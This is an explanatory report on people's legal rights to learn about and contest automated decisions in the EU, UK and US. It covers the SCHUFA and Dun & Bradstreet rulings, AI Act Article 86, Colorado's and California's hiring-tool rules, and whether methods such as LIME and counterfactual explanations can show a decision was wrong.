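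If that argument had succeeded, she could not have got an explanation from anyone. The lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as making a decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, implementing or ending a contract with the person. Richard de la Tour (2024) summarises the ruling this way in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as advocate general, an adviser who proposes an answer before the judges rule.

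The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for employers or vets tenants for landlords, provided that its clients rarely depart from its results. It is unclear how rare such departures must be. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A lender whose officers overrule the score in a third of cases might well fall outside the ruling. The applicant knows only about her own refusal, and the lender holds the figures on how often its staff overrule the score.

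### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, known in the proceedings as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

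CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed. In October 2019 a federal court held that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h) because it had neither provided the information nor given adequate reasons for withholding it. That judgment was final, but when CK tried to enforce it, the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided the company had already told her enough. She then sued the city.

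Richard de la Tour recounts that the information the company gave CK showed a particularly high credit rating, although she was refused because of a profile that classed her as unable to afford even €10 a month. The Vienna court suspected that the information was untrue and appointed an expert to establish what she would need to check it.

The expert said CK should receive the personal data used in the assessment, the mathematical formula, an intelligible account of every value in it, and the functions that turned facts about her into numbers. To verify all this, the expert said, she would also need a list of at least 25 comparable cases from the same period to which the company had applied the same rule. According to the expert, she could understand her profile and challenge the decision only with the formula and those functions. The company replied that its algorithm was a trade secret.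 The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in the federal court.

The Court held that she has a genuine right to an explanation of the decision about her. The company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if the process is complicated, but it need not hand over the algorithm. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be a proper explanation, because it would not be concise or intelligible to an ordinary person. For profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

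The expert considered what CK would need to verify the company's account, while the Court focused mainly on what she would need to understand it and respond. CK noticed that something was wrong without seeing any formula, but only because the company's account contradicted the refusal. If the company had told her that she scored badly because she had moved house too often, the explanation would have been clear and plausible, but she could not have checked whether it was true.

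Austrian law had generally excluded access that would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that a member state may not decide the matter in advance. A company that invokes a trade secret, or the privacy of other people in its data, must send the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. A company therefore cannot refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret, but the applicant, who has the strongest reason to check the material, may never see it. The Vienna court had foreseen this drawback and had asked whether the authority or court could itself check that the company's information was accurate. The Court's answer concerns how much to disclose, so an authority could follow it fully without testing whether the score was right.

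### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's right to an explanation fails most obviously when a human decides with a machine's help, the arrangement that the AI Act's human oversight rules are meant to encourage. Two other provisions of the AI Act partly fill the gap.

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people if a high-risk AI system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The duty covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include tools for hiring, marking exams, scoring credit, granting public benefits and pricing life and health insurance. A separate directive governs what people must be told when police use such systems. Notice matters because the rejected job applicant in the earlier table seldom knows that software ranked her, and without knowing that, she would not ask for an explanation.

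Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the decision and of the main elements of the decision itself. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure such as water or electricity supply.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
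- The person considers that these effects harm her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives her the same right, and no EU or national law makes a lawful exception.

The condition about harm depends on what the person herself considers harmful, so she need not prove the harm before asking for an explanation. The condition about other EU laws makes Article 86 a fallback. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) points out that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides the explanation. BEUC is the European Consumer Organisation, which campaigned for the article.

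Annex III leaves out many medical uses of AI. Emergency triage is on the list, but AI built into a medical device generally counts as high-risk under a different annex, which neither provision covers. A program that drafts clinic letters is not on the list. A provider may also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. The table shows what four people could demand.

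| Situation | Copy and correction of own data | Explanation | Right to contest under GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor signs a letter that an AI scribe drafted | Yes | No | No |
| Software alone refuses a loan | Yes | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes, if the lender relies on contract or consent |
| A lender refuses a loan, drawing strongly on an agency's score | Yes | Yes, from the agency under the GDPR | In principle, against the score |
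| A recruiter weighs an AI ranking and rejects an applicant | Yes | Yes, under Article 86 once it takes effect | No |

The applicant in the last row will be able to learn what part the ranking played, but Article 86 does not oblige the employer to reconsider. She can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 that someone has broken the AI Act. The authority's task is to enforce the Act, so her complaint may not get her the interview.

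### When these rights begin

On 13 May 2026, EU governments confirmed a deal to amend the AI Act, according to dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The postponed deadlines have been law since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The duties for systems listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. Article 26(11) concerns only Annex III systems, so it is postponed to 2 December 2027.

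The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter, on enforcement and remedies, which was originally due to apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, and older guides give that date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of providers and deployers, but not Article 86. If the final wording of Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, follows that proposal, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 but does not yet cover any systems, because the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An employer would probably make this argument against an applicant who invoked Article 86 today. For practical purposes, December 2027 is the safer date to assume.

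### A sedative or a remedy?

Some lawyers doubt that these explanations will help anyone catch an error. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025), a researcher in information law at the University of Amsterdam, argues that the right to an explanation is turning from a way to hold organisations to account into something that calms people down. He welcomed *SCHUFA* for closing a glaring loophole but thinks *Dun & Bradstreet* makes accountability harder.

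The Court excluded material too technical for a lay person, which he reads as covering the training data as well as the formula. He argues that the controller therefore selects and writes everything the affected person sees, and has an interest in not being caught. Some models are also so opaque that even an honest controller cannot reliably say why they produced a particular output. People have, in his words, "a right to an explanation — not a right to an accurate explanation". He adds that the trade-secret procedure makes matters worse, because it sends disputes to overworked authorities and companies can use it to delay.

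Metikoš considers the argument that an explanation may be worth having simply because it builds trust, even if it does not help anyone change the decision. Research on procedural justice suggests that people value openness and a chance to take part even when neither affects the result. But he replies that the same effect leaves people open to manipulation. For example, a kind and sensible letter can lead someone to accept a decision she should challenge.

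BEUC reads the same judgment more hopefully. In its view, the Court required an explanation to be detailed enough for the person to use her other rights, including the right to an effective remedy in court. BEUC also relies on an earlier case, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court held that people need enough information to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether going to court is worthwhile. BEUC would apply this reasoning to Article 86, so that an explanation would have to let a consumer recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to tell her about the system or a lack of effective human oversight. She could then complain to the authority.

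It calls for official guidelines that tell deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give its reasons for refusing within a short deadline. This would help people who do not know they have anything to ask about.

The weak point in BEUC's plan is that it expects the explanation to expose biased data or poor validation. A deployer that wrote such an explanation would be admitting to a breach, so Metikoš's point about incentives applies fully. BEUC itself warns that, without guidelines, the right may become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC and Metikoš differ mainly on the remedy. BEUC would try guidelines first and consider legislation if they fail, while Metikoš would use Article 86 to demand models simple enough to explain faithfully, and as much access as possible for critical outsiders.

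The phrase about accuracy is somewhat overstated. The Court did require an account of the "actual" profiling, so a company that invents one breaks the law. The ruling also does not stop a judge from appointing an expert, as the Vienna court did. In practice, however, CK had to go through several rounds of litigation before anybody examined whether the account was true. BEUC's optimism seems justified for wrong data, which an applicant can recognise once the lender names them, but Metikoš's argument is stronger for wrong inferences.

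### The changes now under negotiation

The EU may soon change these rights. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws, including the GDPR. The part that delayed the AI Act has passed, but the part on data is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a common text.

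The Commission wanted to replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. The conditions would have been much the same as today's exceptions, but an exception to a prohibition is more likely to be read narrowly than a permission. The governments rejected the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition with its limited exemptions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, had already welcomed the move away from the Commission's proposal.

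The compromise kept a clarification that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision instead. At present, an applicant can argue that automation was not "necessary" for her loan because the bank has staff who assess loans. That argument would no longer work, so more people would probably face fully automated refusals. Some of them might be better off than now, because an automated refusal under the contract exception brings rights to an explanation and to human review, while a refusal that an officer has considered in a hurry may bring neither.

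The change to access requests could matter more. The GDPR already lets a controller charge for or refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission proposed that people who use the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data" should count as abusing it. It also proposed lowering the burden of proof on controllers that call a request excessive, and treating overly broad requests as excessive. Under these rules, the patient in *FT v DW*, who wanted his records for a claim against his dentist, would have had some difficulty getting them.

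The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, instead uses the test of whether the controller can demonstrate an "abusive intention". Its examples include a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, or who makes it solely to obtain compensation. Repeated requests would not automatically be excessive, and a controller that refused would have to give its reasons. But the draft also counts a request as abusive if it is made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A woman who asks her insurer for the data behind a refusal, a week before the hearing, intends to affect the procedure, and the insurer will consider that effect adverse. A court would probably not find her request abusive on that basis, but the insurer could still refuse it first and leave her to complain. The draft would also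 let data protection authorities reject abusive complaints under a similar test.

The wording above dates from June, and the governments negotiated for four more months. Cornelißen reports that under the October position, companies should find it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but that the Council's press release does not specify to what extent.

Trade secrets were among the most disputed subjects. Germany and several other states, including France, Italy and Spain, wanted stronger protection, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, and Germany still thought the protection too weak in October. The June draft, however, would add the new ground for refusal to the Data Act, a separate law that gives users access to data from connected products such as cars and machines. This ground would let companies withhold trade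 secrets that might leak to countries with weaker legal protection. Under that wording, someone in CK's position could still insist that an authority or court examine the company's secrecy claim.

Supporters of the package argue that the current rules cost too much for what they achieve. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, who expects the changes to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Some businesses think the Council did not go far enough. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's retreat from simplification a step in entirely the wrong direction. Access requests can also be a burden, since an organisation may have to search years of email for someone who mainly wants a settlement payment.

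Opponents reply that the people who most need access are often in dispute with whoever holds the data. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal weakens the data rights of every worker in the EU and criticises the Commission for making it without a full impact assessment. Uber drivers, among others, have used access requests in disputes over their work. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* credits the governments with listening to such concerns but still sees "dangerous risks" in what remains of the proposal.

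Existing law already deals with the clearest abuse. In March 2026 the Court of Justice accepted that even a single access request can be an abuse of rights (Wery, 2026, *Droit d'accès*). New wording would therefore most affect people with mixed or adversarial motives, and someone who believes she lost a loan or a job because of a machine's error usually has both. Supporters of the change would have a stronger case if they could show how many abusive requests controllers must still answer after that ruling.

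### The UK's different route

The UK has relaxed its rules on automated decisions further than the Council would. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions about people by solely automated means on most of the legal grounds the GDPR recognises, rather than only three as before. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. These require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

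In return for this freedom, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards let a British applicant refused by software challenge the decision in much the same ways as a German applicant can, but the British applicant can no longer argue that the software should not have decided at all.

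In UK law, a decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This is more explicit than the EU text and makes it harder to argue that a caseworker who approves every score is meaningfully involved. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could widen or narrow the safeguards without a new Act.

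Under the 2025 Act, an organisation answering an access request need only make a "reasonable and proportionate" search, which largely confirms earlier British practice. Since June 2026, organisations have had to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. The Act has no equivalent to Article 86, so people have no general right to learn what part a machine played in a decision that a human made with its help.

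The two leading European judgments do not bind British courts either. British courts may take account of rulings the Court of Justice has made since the end of 2020, but they need not follow them. If a British lender rejects an applicant based on a credit agency's score, and the agency says it only supplied information, the applicant will have to persuade a judge to adopt the reasoning in SCHUFA before she can demand an explanation from the agency.

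## What may people in the United States see and challenge?

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so what people can learn about a decision depends on what the decision is about. People turned down for loans have the strongest rights. These rights date from the 1970s and apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender can't avoid them by having an officer approve the software's recommendation, the way it can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

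The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot meet this requirement by saying only that she fell short of its internal standards or of a qualifying score.

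Credit bureaus are companies that collect people's borrowing and payment records. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant based even partly on a bureau's report must name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors behind that score. The applicant then has 60 days to ask for a free copy of her file, and she may dispute anything in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify.

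Suppose a lender refuses a woman a car loan because of an unpaid account. She orders her credit file and finds that the account is a credit card belonging to someone with a similar name. She disputes the entry, the card company cannot match the debt to her, and the bureau deletes it. The two laws gave her nearly everything a verifier needs: she knew where to look, saw the data, could judge whether they were right, and could get them corrected. But the lender does not have to reopen her application, so she has to apply again.

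She gets much less if every entry is accurate but the lender's model has misjudged her. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against her. No one is required to investigate the model, including the bureau, which only has to investigate the entries in her file.

### How often are credit files wrong?

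The best figures date from 2013, when the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, published a study of 1,001 people who reviewed their credit files at the three national bureaus with an assistant's help. Twenty-six percent found at least one error that might matter to their credit. After they disputed the errors, the bureaus changed the files of 206 people (21 percent), and 129 (13 percent) had a credit score change. About 5 percent of all participants moved into a better risk band, which might have got them a cheaper loan.

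In 2015, the Commission followed up with 121 people whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Thirty-seven now accepted that the disputed information was right, but 84 still believed their files contained a mistake.

A later figure is higher but harder to interpret. In 2024, Consumer Reports and the nonprofit WorkMoney asked more than 4,300 volunteers to check their credit reports, and 44 percent reported an error. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, and the organisers did not put the reported errors through a dispute process, so the higher figure does not prove that credit reports have become less accurate.

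Bureaus and lenders had been using the files in the Commission's study without correcting the errors. The people described in the files found those errors, but they had help from an assistant, which most applicants do not have.

### Can a lender blame a complicated model?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, said in a 2022 circular that a lender breaks the law if it uses a model too opaque to yield specific reasons for its credit decisions. A second circular, in 2023, added that lenders may not simply choose the closest reason on the regulator's sample form. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason.

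In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2024 circular on scores that employers buy to assess workers. Losing a circular would change little for credit, because the withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B in place. They require lenders to give specific reasons for refusals, even when a lender uses a model it cannot explain. Guidance mattered more for hiring, where it applied an old law to a new kind of product.

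### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado has tried to extend rights like these well beyond credit. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out yearly impact assessments. The state repealed the Act before it took effect. In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, Levi and Ghaemmaghami attribute the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government that the Act was too prescriptive.

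The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the impact assessments and relies on notices and individual requests, which moves much of the work of finding errors from the deployer to the affected person. An impact assessment can show that a hiring tool rejects older applicants too often, but an applicant sees only her own rejection.

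The Act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but it largely exempts most health-care providers and insurers that follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms. It also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or draft information for human review, so it would not have helped Rebecca Green with her urologist's letter. An American patient in her position would rely on HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which lets patients obtain their records and request amendments.

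A tool falls under the Act if its output *materially influences* a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or narrowing the choices. Incidental and clerical uses do not count. Unlike the GDPR's test, this one does not depend on whether a human made the final decision.

The attorney general had to turn the definition into rules. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, the August draft offered two tests. The first would exempt an output from the Act only if its effect was trivial or incidental. The second would exempt any output that was not a substantial factor, which would make it easier for businesses to argue that their tools fall outside the law. By October the state had chosen the second, more lenient test. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing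 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

Colorado's rules also contain a presumption that favours the affected person. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the state's attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. If a tool scores or ranks an applicant and the employer reviews the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had, and whether she had the authority to disagree with the result. European applicants can seldom find out any of this.

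### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer in Denver receives 400 applications for one job. A hiring tool scores each from 0 to 100, and the recruiter opens only the 50 with the highest scores. A woman who scored 41 receives a short rejection email.

As of December 2026, a job applicant has no general right to learn that a tool scored her. A few places, such as Illinois and New York City, require employers to tell applicants about certain tools, but most places do not. If an employer buys a background check on her from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the employer to give her a copy before rejecting her.

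From January, the Colorado Act requires the employer to tell her that it uses such a tool, although a prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain her rights. It must also give her a simple way to request the names of the tool and its developer and the types and sources of data used, as far as the developer has supplied them.

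The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) went further and borrowed from credit law. Employers would have to give specific principal reasons, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If the tool inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from her address and work history, the employer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. This would help with the kind of error that credit notices handle worst, because an applicant can object to a stated inference even when the data are right.

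Her options depend on the error. If the tool misread the dates on her CV and recorded a two-year gap in employment, she can have the gap corrected and ask the employer to reconsider. If the data are right but the score underrates her, she cannot have it changed, because the Act does not require anyone to correct opinions, predictions or scores.

She can still ask for human review, which may be the most useful right in the Act. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, which here is her application, and must not default to the tool's output. She does not have to prove, or even identify, an error to get a review. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, will give an applicant in Europe a right to an explanation but not to human review.

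The employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 350 applicants whose files the recruiter never opened asked for a ten-minute review, the reviews would take about 58 hours, and the employer would probably refuse. If 20 asked, the reviews would take less than three and a half hours. Byte Back reports that under the August draft, whether a review is reasonable would depend on the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the employer's capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers. Review would be presumed reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. Losing one job opening would probably not qualify. The employer may also have hired somebody by the time the explanation arrives, and the Act does not require it to hold the job open.

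### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million or data on 100,000 people.

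If the Denver employer were a large Californian one, the rules would probably cover the woman who scored 41, because the recruiter never opened her application. She could ask for the tool's output and an explanation of how the tool processed her information and how the business used the result. If the recruiter had instead opened all 400 applications and spent a minute on each with the scores in view, the employer would argue that a human was involved. If the employer was right, she would lose these rights, though in Colorado the Act could still cover the decision.

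Californian businesses must generally let people either opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. Tools that solely assess an applicant's ability to do the job are exempt if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Applicants can't tell whether a tool meets these conditions, because checking would require data on many applicants and on how the people hired later performed. An employer that wrongly believes its tool works could therefore deny an appeal to the people the tool has misjudged.

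The table shows what she could do under each set of rules.

| | Learns of the tool | Sees her score | Corrects her data | Gets a human to reconsider | Can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most states in December 2026 | No | No | No | No | No, but can sue for discrimination |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the score is a consumer report | Yes, before rejection | Yes, in the copy of the report | Yes, through the vendor | No | Yes |
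| Colorado from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, under the October draft | Yes | If commercially reasonable | No |
| California from January 2027, if software replaced human judgement | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes, under general privacy law | Unless the hiring exception applies | No |

### Old laws and new hiring tools

The row on the Fair Credit Reporting Act depends on whether AI scores of job applicants are *consumer reports*, a question raised in a California lawsuit. In January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants for large employers, arguing that its scores are consumer reports. The Act defines the term broadly enough to include information about a person's character or personal characteristics that an agency supplies for hiring decisions. Eightfold denies gathering data in the way the plaintiffs describe and says it uses data that applicants share and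 employers provide.

If the plaintiffs are right, an employer that uses such a score must show the applicant the report before rejecting her, and the vendor must investigate her disputes. The CFPB took a similar view in the 2024 circular that it later withdrew. The withdrawal deprived the plaintiffs of a helpful authority, but it did not change the statute, which courts interpret for themselves. Even if the plaintiffs win, a vendor could try to keep its rankings private under an exception in the Act, which lets an agency leave out risk scores or similar "predictors" when it discloses a person's file. The employer's separate duty to hand over the report would then matter more.

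*Mobley v. Workday* is a discrimination case brought by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, who says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the screening of applicants to it. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on a preliminary basis as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

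Workday made much the same argument as SCHUFA. A single applicant also cannot show a pattern, but Mobley's suit could overcome that obstacle because a collective can seek data on everyone the software screened. The suit is little help to someone whom a tool misjudged for reasons unrelated to age, race, disability or another protected characteristic, such as a badly formatted CV, which may be the Denver applicant's problem.

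### Who will enforce the new rights?

Applicants cannot sue under Colorado's new Act; only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If he thinks a company could fix a violation, he must first give it notice and 60 days to do so, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The requirement to offer this *cure period* expires in 2030. An employer that failed to send the Denver applicant an explanation could cure the violation by sending it late, when it may no longer help her get the job.

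Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the federal government moved to join the case on xAI's side. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* quotes the court order, which also covers any replacement law enacted in that legislative session. The attorney general may not start an investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described enforcement as suspended in October. If that remains so in January and the court has not ruled, employers will owe applicants explanations that the state cannot make them provide. Even if Colorado later wins, the order will bar the state from pursuing violations from that period.

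Businesses have argued for narrower duties. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objects that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. Crenshaw argues that employers cannot trace every source of a vendor's data, that applicants could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates, and that the state has never calculated what compliance would cost. He wanted at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules.

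Crenshaw's strongest objection is to the presumption of influence. The October draft presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed its output and reached a consistent result. But if a recruiter rejects someone for lacking a required licence, a low score from the tool doesn't show why she did it, so this objection is right. Crenshaw also argues that the presumption removes the incentive to have a human review applications, which seems mistaken. The draft let employers rebut the presumption by showing that somebody had independently reviewed substantial information, so employers that wanted to avoid it had a reason to conduct and record such reviews.

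The state has tried to reassure businesses by promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that Crenshaw quotes and considers too vague to plan around. It is also discouraging for applicants, since most errors are neither egregious nor intentional. EPIC, a privacy group, complained in October that the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility.

Consumer advocates have good reason to worry that rights go unused if people can't enforce them in court. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's work on the Act, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. In contrast, someone who proves a wilful breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act can recover legal fees and between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, so lawyers have a reason to take small cases and combine them. This helps to explain why the plaintiffs in the Eightfold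 case sued under that law, which dates from 1970. But private suits can also punish a company for a defective form that harmed nobody.

New York City left enforcement of its rules on hiring tools to an agency that waits for complaints, but the small number of complaints did not mean that employers were complying. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to commission bias audits of certain hiring tools and to notify applicants. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the city's enforcement agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had also examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

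Colorado's own records will provide only part of this information. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has brought and cure periods he has offered. The Act does not require employers to report how many applicants asked for human review or how often the reviewer changed the result. If few people ask, legislators will not know whether that is because the tools made few errors or because applicants never found the link to request a review.

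## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

In the dispute over CK's phone contract, the Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call such a statement a *counterfactual explanation*. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as an explanation that lay people can understand and that companies can give without revealing how their models work. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

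Wachter and colleagues hoped that such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. If the applicant in their example actually earns £50,000, she can see from the explanation that the bank has the wrong figure. They point out that without the explanation, she might have to check tens of thousands of records to find the mistake.

Two other methods are common. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which estimates how much each fact about a person raises or lowers her score. A program makes many altered copies of her loan application, runs them through the lender's model, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The formula might show that, for someone like her, every extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points. Anchors, which the same researchers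 published in 2018, looks for a short rule that almost always settles the decision. It might find that the model refuses nearly everyone similar to her who has a low bank balance and wants more than 31 months to repay, whatever else is in the application.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected people to compare such explanations with what they already know. They tested a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Selbst and Barocas applied the same idea in 2018 to contesting decisions. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, she can object that this makes no sense.

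The religion example shows why this might disappoint her. LIME gave the researchers a good reason not to use the program, but it did not show that the program had misclassified any particular post.

### What counts as a wrong decision?

Freiesleben and colleagues make this doubt precise by distinguishing three decisions that a lender could make about the same person:

- The *normatively correct decision* is to approve the loan if she would in fact repay it, and otherwise to refuse.
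- The *epistemically correct decision* is to approve if p(x) > τ. Here x stands for the true facts about her that the lender takes into account, p(x) is the true probability that a person with those facts repays, and τ is the lender's threshold.
- The *actual decision* is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data the lender has on file and p̂ is its model's estimate of the probability.

In the earlier lending example, where the threshold is 0.80, refusing someone who would have repaid but whose probability of repaying was 0.75 is normatively incorrect but epistemically correct. The lender accepted such errors when it chose its threshold, but not the error of refusing a woman whose true probability is 0.85 because its model underestimates that probability or her file lists someone else's debt.

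"Normative" refers here to the lender's own principles, which may or may not be just. Freiesleben and colleagues start from those principles because most disputes never reach a court. In a negotiation, an applicant has a better chance if she can show that the lender has failed by its own standards. They rank the claims she could make from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the applicant claims | Evidence that can support it |
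|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would in fact repay | Relevant facts that the model leaves out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data put her above the threshold | Errors in her data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about somebody similar to her | A counterfactual explanation or Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
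| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for somebody similar to her | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on real German credit data and found that it refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more improved the score. The model is clearly making a mistake, but the mistake may be approving 1,382 rather than refusing 1,344. In that case, the applicant would still be refused after the model was corrected.

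One of their counterexamples, slightly adapted, shows how this can happen. Suppose the threshold for a loan is 0.50 and a faulty model gives each applicant a score that is double their true probability of repaying, at least at the lower end of the scale. A woman whose true probability is 0.20 scores 0.40, and the lender refuses her. A similar applicant whose true probability is 0.26 scores 0.52 and gets a loan. The woman can fairly complain that the lender treated two similar people differently, but its mistake was approving the other applicant.

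A surprising LIME result is even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong, because the model's estimates can be wrong without putting anyone on the wrong side of the threshold. LIME's simple formula may also fit the lender's model badly, in which case the surprising result comes from LIME.

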